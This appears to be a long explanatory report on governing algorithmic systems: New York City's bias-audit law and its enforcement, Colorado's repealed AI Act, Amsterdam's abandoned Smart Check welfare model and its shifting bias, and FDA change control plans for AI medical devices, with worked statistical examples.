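The scoring rate can miss a disparity in who gets interviewed, because few employers use the median to decide whom to interview. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 5/15 = 0.33. Under the city's definition, the audit would still be correct to report 1.00.

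Applicants who don't state their race or sex are another gap. The auditor must report how many there are but leaves them out of the calculations. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, a study presented at the FAccT conference on algorithmic fairness in 2025, worked out how much difference they could make. If a tool selected s of the a known applicants in a group, and x more applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

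s/(a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(a + x)

The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. In the city's first example, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. Another 250 applicants are unknown, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27 if other groups' rates stay the same.

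An impact ratio also can't show whether the tool is good at choosing employees. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.00 for every large group. The city's audit doesn't cover whether a screening device measures what the job requires, though Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that this is the question under the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

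### No pass mark and no required remedy

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 for Black women can publish the figure, notify candidates and keep using the tool without investigating the cause or breaking this law. The employer might still be breaking other laws. The city's Commission on Human Rights separately enforces a ban on discrimination, and a rejected applicant could use the published figure as evidence.

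There is a sensible argument against setting a pass mark. As the table above shows, a fixed threshold of 0.8 would penalise small employers for chance results and let large ones pass despite real differences. Publishing audits could also put pressure on employers without the city having to decide which tools are unlawful, but only if employers publish them and people read them.

Burrows, who chaired the EEOC, says the Trump administration is attacking protection against disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a group whether or not anyone intended to. The four-fifths rule is a way of spotting such practices. New York City's own rule still requires employers to calculate impact ratios, but they may have less reason to fear federal action over a low one.

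### How many employers published audits

Few employers published anything in the law's first months. For a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit might not use a covered tool, or might have decided its tool wasn't covered. They called this "null compliance".

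Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for a particular position or use. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a report, although an industry report found that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may not meet the law's definition, so the gap doesn't measure non-compliance.

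The researchers found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier study's finding that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit contains 20 ratios and each has a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. Some of the low ratios probably reflect small groups rather than biased tools. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, and none from comparing men with women.

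Missing information is a more serious problem. In 83% of audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. When Gerchick and colleagues calculated the limits described above, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case for each group, which they accept is unlikely. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

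Some of the test data were close to worthless. In one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function, and in another, every group had exactly the same selection rate. Only 16% of reports used test data, but historical data had problems too, because pooling across employers made it hard to tell how many applicants had applied to the employer that posted the report.

Auditors even disagreed about how to calculate the impact ratio. Under the city's definition, it can't exceed 1 because the denominator is always the highest group's rate. Yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. To make results comparable, a written procedure needs to specify which groups count and how to handle missing data, as well as the formula.

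Two of the six authors, Gerchick and Ana Gutiérrez, work at the American Civil Liberties Union, an advocacy group, and the other four work at universities. The team published its data and code, so anyone who suspects a slant can check the figures.

### How the city enforced the law

DCWP relied mainly on complaints. It received only two about automated hiring tools from July 2023 to June 2025, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, examined the agency's work over the same period and published the results on 2 December 2025 as Report 2024-N-6.

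The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information line, and posing as people with a complaint. DLA Piper reports that 75% of these calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

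Better call handling would solve only part of the problem. Rejected applicants rarely know why an employer turned them down, and those who never received a notice may not know that the employer used a tool. An employer that ignores the law completely is therefore the least likely to attract a complaint.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. The staff blamed the difference on DCWP's failure to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

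Academics and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers that had published audits, and all 32 companies came from those lists. The figures therefore show how well DCWP reviewed employers that had tried to comply, but they can't show how many others failed to publish a required audit.

DCWP's commissioner had warned a city council committee that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described its approach as "education-first".

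In its reply to the Comptroller, DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and more technical help with reviews. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found. Without that study and that process, DCWP will probably keep missing employers that publish nothing.

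### What changed in 2026

Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the agency's commissioner in January 2026. His first priorities were hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). DCWP's *Testimony Fiscal Year 2027 Executive Budget Hearing* (2026) describes a "compliance blitz" of notices to various industries at the start of the year.

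DCWP now has more of the resources that Mayuga said it lacked. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from November, reports a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. The alert lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. In an autumn speech, Levine stressed enforcing existing laws on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

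The city does not appear to have announced a penalty under Local Law 144 or amended the rule by early December 2026. In August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described what could happen "if" DCWP carried out the Comptroller's recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect municipal employees, but adds no duties for private employers.

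### What a yearly date misses

Under Local Law 144, only the age of the audit triggers re-evaluation. An employer must stop using a tool if its latest audit is more than a year old. Anyone who knows the audit date can check this, which is an advantage over a trigger that depends on someone's judgement.

The drawback of a yearly audit is that the tool can change the next day. Suppose the insurer's auditor reports an impact ratio of 0.95 for women on 1 March. On 2 March the vendor retrains the tool, and the ratio falls to 0.70. If 1,000 people apply each month, the insurer can assess about 12,000 applicants with the retrained tool before it needs another audit. Throughout that time, its website will still show the ratio of 0.95, which was measured on the old version.

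Readers of the summary may be unable to tell whether a tool has changed, because the rule doesn't require a version number. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits. Some employers had also posted the new audit at the old one's web address, which removed the earlier results.

A new audit may not contain new evidence either. The rule limits the age of the audit but not the age of the data, and some 2024 audits seem to have used data from the same period as the previous year's audits. The yearly deadline also didn't always prompt a new audit. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, though some employers may have stopped using the tool.

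Changes other than retraining also matter. The insurer could raise the score it requires for an interview, use the tool for a different job or start advertising to different applicants. Bias can also shift once a system is in use, as Amsterdam found with a welfare model. An organisation's own procedure should therefore require a test at least once a year, and sooner after changes such as a new model version, a new cut-off score or a new kind of job. The insurer would also need a contract that requires the vendor to report changes.

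### Colorado's attempt to add a second trigger

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, passed in 2024 and covered AI that played a substantial part in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. It would have required deployers to complete an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of an "intentional and substantial modification". Retraining the insurer's tool on 2 March could therefore have required a new assessment by the end of May.

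The event trigger applied only to deliberate changes that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination, so somebody had to predict the effect of a change before knowing whether to assess it. It also excluded changes that resulted from a system learning in use, if the deployer had anticipated and documented them in the first assessment, so this drift would not have been assessed until the yearly review.

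The act also gave legal weight to the NIST framework. Deployers needed a risk management programme, and the framework was one of the standards for judging whether the programme was reasonable. A company that discovered and corrected a violation could also defend itself by showing that it otherwise followed the framework. This would have given companies a strong reason to adopt the framework, which is voluntary. But because NIST lets users choose which subcategories to apply, a court would have had to decide how much of the framework a company needed to follow.

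None of this took effect. The legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026, then repealed it in May 2026 with SB 26-189.

The case for repeal was partly about cost. A small company that bought a hiring tool would have had to assess a system it didn't build, using information that only the vendor had. Businesses also objected to uncertain terms, such as "substantial modification", and to the prospect of different rules in every state. Governor Jared Polis had raised similar concerns when he signed the act in 2024, and had also objected that it regulated discriminatory results regardless of intent. Opponents could add that discrimination in hiring and lending was already illegal.

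Critics of the repeal rightly respond to that last argument that existing law mostly helps people after they have been harmed, and only if they can find evidence of it. A rejected applicant who doesn't know that a tool scored them can't easily bring a case. The assessments would have made companies look for problems before anyone was harmed and keep a record that the state's attorney general could request. The worry about cost is a stronger argument for repeal, but it could have justified lighter duties for small deployers instead.

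New York's experience partly supports each side. Employers' audits there were often incomplete and sometimes meaningless, which suggests that a legal duty to assess doesn't guarantee a useful assessment. But the worst failures arose because employers could decide whether the law applied to them and the enforcing agency barely checked. Colorado might also have had too little checking, since only the attorney general could have enforced its act.

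Illinois and Connecticut regulate AI in hiring without requiring bias audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and has required them to tell employees when they use AI for covered decisions. Connecticut's SB 5, which sets rules for hiring tools from October 2027, also relies on notices. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, Connecticut courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. Testing is optional, but an employer that doesn't test may have little evidence to offer if a rejected applicant sues.

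## How Amsterdam tested a welfare model for bias before and during a pilot

New York City's audit law requires employers to publish results that show bias, but not to correct the bias. Amsterdam tried to correct bias in Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city began designing the model in 2019, tested it for bias, adjusted it and then piloted it on live applications in 2023. The adjustment seemed to have worked until the pilot, when the model wrongly flagged a different set of people and the city abandoned it.

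The fullest account comes from a 2025 investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the technical analysis. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the reporters' tests themselves and sent back totals. The tests didn't reproduce all of the city's earlier figures exactly, but the results were substantively the same.

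### What the city wanted from the model

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators. The investigators can request bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes make unannounced home visits. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser at the city, in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

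The city wanted Smart Check to take over this first screening and send fewer people to investigators, with a larger share of those cases containing errors. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the aim was to keep people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible, because recipients must repay any money they weren't entitled to. The city projected that the model would save up to 125 people from debt collection and €2.4 million a year.

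Smart Check couldn't reject anyone. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register (a public list of government algorithms), describes three human steps after Smart Check flagged an application. One employee checked whether the application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third, from another department, made the decision. A wrongly flagged applicant could still face an intrusive investigation and a delayed payment.

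### What the model learned from

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, to give each application a risk score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for investigation. The city chose a type of model called an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a contribution from each characteristic, so staff could see what had raised a score.

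The team left gender, nationality and age out of the 15 characteristics, along with likely substitutes such as postcodes. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) names the use of sensitive information as a frequent cause of bias. But leaving it out isn't enough to prevent bias, because the remaining characteristics may still be more common in one group than another. The city could check for this only by comparing results by nationality and gender, so the testers needed that information even though the model didn't use it.

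The training data also had problems. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to repeat those mistakes. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. A model trained on such cases will tend to flag too many people unless someone corrects for the difference.

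### Four ways to compare two groups

Before testing for bias, the city had to decide how to measure it. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model. In this table, "blameless" applicants are those whose applications didn't warrant investigation.

| Measure | Calculation within each group | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged ÷ whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
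| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ blameless applicants | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Roughly half the applicants behind these figures deserved investigation, so the percentages are probably much higher than they would be for ordinary applicants.

The city chose the false positive share to measure bias because it wanted to spread the harm of unwarranted investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that measure too focused on the model's efficiency.

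The choice of measure affects how serious the bias looks. By the city's measure, which divides wrongful flags by everyone in the group, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. By the false positive rate, which covers only people who did not deserve investigation, they were 70% more likely. The figures imply that only about 40% of non-Dutch applicants were blameless, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants, so the city's measure understates the risk to a blameless non-Dutch applicant. The false discovery rate, the share of flags that were wrong, was higher for Dutch applicants, so by that measure the bias runs the other way.

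The false positive share is easier to measure than the false positive rate, because the city only had to check the applications that the model flagged. The rate also requires an estimate of how many unflagged applicants had done nothing wrong.

### The first test and the correction

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

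The city also checked its caseworkers' decisions for bias, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with a model. The caseworkers' errors showed the opposite pattern to the model's, affecting women and Dutch citizens more often. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers.

The team tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data, making some past cases count more than others. Suppose investigators had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western cases as worth investigating. If each of those non-Western cases counts as 0.83 of a case and each of those Western cases as 1.25, both groups have 50 cases labelled worth investigating. The remaining cases get the opposite weights, 1.25 for non-Western and 0.83 for Western, so they also total 50 in each group. Nationality then no longer predicts the label, so the model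 is less likely to rely on characteristics that tend to accompany it. These numbers are invented, but the city adjusted its weights in the same directions.

After reweighting, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants were almost the same. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, said, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

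The city had not tried to correct any other bias, and the gap between men and women remained. Full-time parents were already more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants, and that gap grew. The city missed this because its bias analysis didn't cover whether applicants had children. A team that adjusts a model for one group therefore needs to repeat the test for all the others.

### Why equal on one measure can mean unequal on another

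Reweighting also widened the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. To see how that can happen, suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups. In group A, 20 applications deserve investigation, and in group B, 50 do. In each group, the model catches 60% of the applications that deserve investigation and wrongly flags ten others.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
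| Deserve investigation | 20 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 12 | 30 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 10 |
| **False positive share** | **10%** | **10%** |
| False positive rate | 10/80 = 12.5% | 10/50 = 20% |
| False discovery rate | 10/22 = 45% | 10/40 = 25% |

This model is perfectly fair by Amsterdam's measure, even though blameless people in group B are more likely to face investigation than blameless people in group A, and people flagged in group A are more likely to be blameless than those flagged in group B.

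The conflict follows from how the measures relate to each other. If p is the share of a group that deserves investigation, r is the share of those people the model catches and d is the false discovery rate, then:

false positive share = (1 − p) × false positive rate = p × r × d/(1 − d)

If the share of people who warrant investigation differs between two groups, but the model wrongly flags the same share of each group, then the false positive rates must differ, because that rate counts only people who don't warrant investigation. The model must also either miss a larger share of the people who warrant investigation in one group or be wrong more often when it flags someone in one group. The only exception is a model that never wrongly flags anyone.

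Reweighting mostly moves errors from one group to another, so the city had to decide which inequality it was prepared to accept. Lighthouse Reports compares this to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. "Always" is slightly too strong, because a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once.

### The pilot

Smart Check began screening live applications in 2023. The city dates the pilot from April to August, while the reporters' technical account says it started in June. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications during the pilot, and its flags now had consequences for applicants. The pilot exposed the problem, at a stage when US federal agencies may skip some safeguards.

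| Stage | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch citizens | Women |
| Original model, 2022 test | Non-Dutch citizens, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost no difference between Western and non-Western | Men |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch citizens | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more applications than the caseworkers had, although the city wanted fewer investigations. It was barely better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny.

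Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a more favourable account, reporting that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The reporters' account is better documented because they published the totals behind it. But their descriptions of the comparison with caseworkers differ somewhat. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, which left nothing to compare it with.

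The register entry still doesn't reflect either version. The city last changed it in September 2025, and it lists Smart Check as out of use. But it still includes the claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and assesses applications better than staff do.

### Why the bias changed direction

Reweighting can't be the whole explanation, because the reweighted model looked balanced by nationality before the pilot and unbalanced during it, so something other than the weights must have changed. The weights may still have contributed, since an adjustment that exactly offsets a bias among one set of applicants can overcorrect among another. They are less likely to explain the reversal between men and women, because the city didn't reweight by sex, though the result for parents shows that reweighting can have side effects.

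The new bias may have arisen because the people who applied in the summer of 2023 differed from those who applied in 2021 and 2022 in ways that affected their scores. Both groups also differed from the people whose past investigations were in the training data. Lighthouse Reports found the bias hard to explain and didn't trace it to any particular change in who applied.

Chance could also account for some of the 22% gap between women and men. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the test statistic z would be 1.4, well below the usual cut-off of 1.96 for statistical significance. If the shares were 20% and 24.4%, the gap would still be 22%, but z would be 2.1, just above the cut-off. A 22% gap in a pilot of this size is therefore weak evidence of bias unless wrongful flags were common. This fits the city's conclusion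 that it couldn't determine whether the model discriminated.

A more speculative explanation is that investigators may have cleared women and Dutch citizens more readily. A flag only counts as wrong if a human later clears the application, so any screening method would then seem to flag those groups wrongly. This would fit with the pilot's errors falling on the same groups as the caseworkers' errors had. But the 2022 test also relied on human judgement and found the reverse, so this can't explain everything either.

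Lighthouse Reports concludes that the model flagged too many cases probably because its 0.56 threshold was too low. That would be expected, since more than half of the cases in the training data were suspicious. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but the low threshold doesn't explain why the bias reversed.

To separate these causes, an organisation could score the live applications with both the old and new versions of its model. It could also have the same investigators judge a random sample of applications without knowing which ones either version had flagged.

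### Whether the process worked

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The city had required that Smart Check not unintentionally discriminate, and Groot Wassink couldn't say with certainty that the model met this requirement. City council members agreed with the decision the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

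De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months of testing and didn't think the results were a reason to give up. But Bodaar came to think that "perhaps it was unfortunate to immediately use one of the most complicated systems". He says the city won't use AI to evaluate welfare applications again.

The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, had opposed the project since the city presented it in autumn 2021. In March 2022, two months before the first bias test, it advised the city to stop. The council argued that processing everyone's personal data to find fraud was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The team removed age and other variables in response but continued the project.

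Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* now lists Smart Check as an example of involving citizens and calls the council's input valuable. The input was valuable to the design, but the city rejected the council's main advice. In January 2024 the city abolished the council, citing an evaluation that found the council system wasn't working properly. The published decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) doesn't mention Smart Check.

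Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate and researcher who advised the city, also thinks the project should never have reached a pilot. He warned that balancing the model by nationality could still leave it biased against, for example, women with a migration background. New York's audits cover combinations of this kind for race and sex. His more fundamental objection is to judging people by data about others' past behaviour. In his view, the city used every tool recommended in the field of responsible AI and "continued with something that is fundamentally a bad idea".

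Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits AI systems, is more forgiving. He thinks that any solution will take trial and error, and asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human caseworkers. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, makes the general point that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened, which helps explain why a pilot may be necessary. It is also a reason to keep a pilot small, and to repeat the no-consequences test on recent applications first. Repeating that test might have revealed the reversal before anyone faced a needless investigation.

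The process worked as a way of testing a model. The city looked for bias twice, believed the second result even though it contradicted the first, and stopped. But no pilot could meet the condition the city set, because 1,600 applications can't prove the absence of discrimination. If the city had decided in advance how large a gap it would tolerate and how many applications it needed to measure that gap, the team and its critics would at least have known what counted as failure.

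The process worked less well for deciding whether to build the model at all. No bias test could answer the Participation Council's objection about proportionality. The objection belonged in the initial go/no-go decision, which NIST places at the end of MAP, but the city treated it mostly as advice on which variables to remove.

Stopping the model also meant going back to the caseworkers' process, which the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch citizens. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, therefore called the choice "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

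## How US medical device rules decide in advance which updates need a new review

Amsterdam began its pilot without deciding how large a gap between groups would count as failure. In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device can settle such questions with its regulator before changing the device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, can approve a predetermined change control plan, which lists future updates and the tests each one has to pass. If a listed update passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without another review.

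### Why updates were a problem

The FDA reviews devices through three main routes. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is safe and effective. Many others go through the 510(k) route, where the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for lower-risk devices with no such equivalent.

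A manufacturer with a 510(k) device needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in intended use. The rule for devices with premarket approval is stricter, because the effect on safety or effectiveness doesn't have to be significant.

These rules work well enough for a device that changes every few years. But an AI model usually improves when its developer retrains it on new data, and a company that retrained its model every three months might need four submissions a year, so it would be easier to leave a mediocre model unchanged. FDA proposed change control plans in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress added them to the law in December 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

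The law covers plans for any device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write one for AI. FDA issued a new version on 18 August 2025, and its summary describes the same three parts. The details below come from the 2024 text, so a manufacturer would need to check them against the 2025 version.

Plans are optional and the guidance isn't binding, but if a manufacturer departs from an authorised plan, FDA would generally regard the device as "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell. FDA could seize the device or go to court.

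### What a plan contains

The first part, the **description of modifications**, lists the planned changes. FDA recommends keeping the list to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so "improve the model" would be too vague. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

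The second part, the **modification protocol**, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change.

| Part of the protocol | What the manufacturer writes down |
|---|---|
| Data | Where new data will come from, whether they represent the intended patients, and how developers will be kept away from the test data |
| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what starts a retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or signs of drift |
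| Performance tests | Measures, acceptance criteria, statistical methods and the patient groups to examine |
| Update procedure | How the update reaches devices, what users learn about it, and how the manufacturer will monitor the results |

The third part, the **impact assessment**, covers the benefits and risks (including bias) of each change, and how the tests deal with those risks. It also covers the combined effect of the changes, since two updates that are harmless separately might cause harm together.

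In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, an AI system in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms. The plan's acceptance criteria require a significant fall in false alarms and limit how much sensitivity, the share of real emergencies detected, may drop.

FDA gives no figures, so suppose the original system detects 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of two percentage points. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the new version must then be at least 88%. If the new version also detects 90% of n test emergencies, and the original figure is treated as exact, the calculation is:

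lower end = 0.90 − 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10/n)

A criterion must include a sample size. With 500 emergencies, the lower end is 87.4%, and the update fails even though it did just as well as the original. With 1,000, the lower end is 88.1%, and the update passes.

The manufacturer has to compare each update with the original device as well as with the latest version. If it used only the latest version, five updates could each lower sensitivity by two points, taking it from 90% to 80% without any of them breaking the limit. The tests also have to cover performance that the change wasn't supposed to affect, which Amsterdam's tests did not do for parents.

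### Which changes suit a plan

FDA describes three types of change that may be suitable:

- better measured performance, after retraining on the same kind of data from the same kind of patients
- new inputs or compatible equipment, such as another manufacturer's scanner
- some changes in use, such as tuning the model for a subgroup of the original patients once there are enough data about them

A planned change has to keep the device within its intended use. It should generally also keep the device within its indications for use, which describe the conditions and patients the device is for. FDA thinks it would struggle to judge most changes to the indications in advance, but it may make an exception for a narrow one, such as adding a compatible device. Changes too small to need a submission don't belong in a plan, and the manufacturer only has to document them.

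### Three updates to a skin lesion tool

Another of FDA's hypothetical devices analyses pictures of skin lesions to help a primary care provider diagnose them. The manufacturer tested it with one camera. The manufacturer's plan allows it to add smartphones and tablets whose two-dimensional cameras meet a minimum specification, as long as the software performs well enough on them.

The manufacturer first checks whether the plan's description of modifications includes the change. If it does, the manufacturer checks whether it followed the protocol's methods and met the performance criteria. If both answers are yes, it can release the update and file the evidence. If either answer is no, it uses the ordinary rules to decide whether the change needs a new submission.

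| Question | Two more smartphones | A thermographic camera | A version for patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the change in the plan? | Yes | No | No |
| Did it follow the protocol and meet the criteria? | Yes, performance was statistically equivalent | The plan has no test for it | The plan has no test for it |
| Could it significantly affect safety or effectiveness? | The plan already covers this | Yes | Yes |
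| Result | Release, update the labelling, tell users and keep a record | New submission | New submission |

A thermographic camera records heat, so the model would work from a different kind of picture. The version for patients might use the same model and phones, but it changes the intended use from helping a professional make a diagnosis to telling patients whether to see a dermatologist. Nobody with medical training would be there to notice an implausible answer. FDA says the change would introduce many new risks that the plan doesn't address, and a test of the model's accuracy alone wouldn't measure them.

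An unplanned change remains outside the plan even if it produces good results. In another example, the manufacturer of software that spots misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays retrains it on the same images to find collapsed lungs as well. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but it still needs a new submission because nobody had agreed in advance to the function or to how it would be tested.

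### When an update fails its own test

If an update misses its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the update. Relaxing the criteria generally requires a new submission too, because it changes the authorised plan.

The one exception is that the manufacturer may run the test again if it investigates and finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. A corrupted data file would presumably qualify. The exception is reasonable, but a team under pressure to release an update has an incentive to find such a cause, so someone outside the team should probably confirm it.

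Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a version passes by luck. In the alarm example, a version whose true sensitivity is exactly 88% has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer trained 20 such versions and tested each on fresh data, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. A record of every failure at least lets a reviewer see how many versions failed before one passed. FDA also asks manufacturers that reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it.

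An update can also fall outside the plan because of how the manufacturer tested it. FDA's example is software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer makes a planned improvement for one group of patients, but has to test it against a different reference standard (the method of establishing the right answer). The update therefore needs a new submission. Otherwise, a manufacturer could choose a new reference standard after seeing the data and make almost any update pass.

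### Few devices have a plan

Of 168 AI devices that FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had a plan, including 15 in radiology, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. A later research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues in *JAMA Health Forum* also found that most manufacturers of AI devices weren't using plans. The letter calls this a "missed opportunity" to improve devices, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

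Use of these plans could be low even if the idea is good, because a company that never intends to retrain its model doesn't need one. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on monitoring medical AI, notes that manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation. But some companies may lock their models to avoid writing a plan, since it takes a lot of work to write detailed tests for updates that might never happen.

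There is much less evidence about what the plans contain. One published case is Fibresolve, which helps to diagnose a lung-scarring disease without surgery. Its manufacturer updated the model under a plan that FDA had authorised with the original device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The protocol also required a check that the new version was no worse than the old one for subgroups of patients. These requirements are close to what the guidance recommends, but one published update can't show whether the other plans are as strict.

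Outsiders would find it hard to check whether an update had made a device worse for one group of patients. Only 77 of the 168 public summaries for the 2024 devices reported anything about patients' sex, race or ethnicity, and just 26 gave race or ethnicity. Readers of the others couldn't tell which groups the original tests had covered.

### What happens after release

A plan mainly controls changes that the manufacturer makes. A locked model's performance can still drift, for instance because a hospital starts treating older patients or buys new scanners. FDA collects reports of adverse events, but *AEGIS* points out that these can't capture gradual degradation, because it isn't a reportable event. If a model misses 8% of tumours one year and 11% the next, there may never be an incident that anyone recognises as the software's fault.

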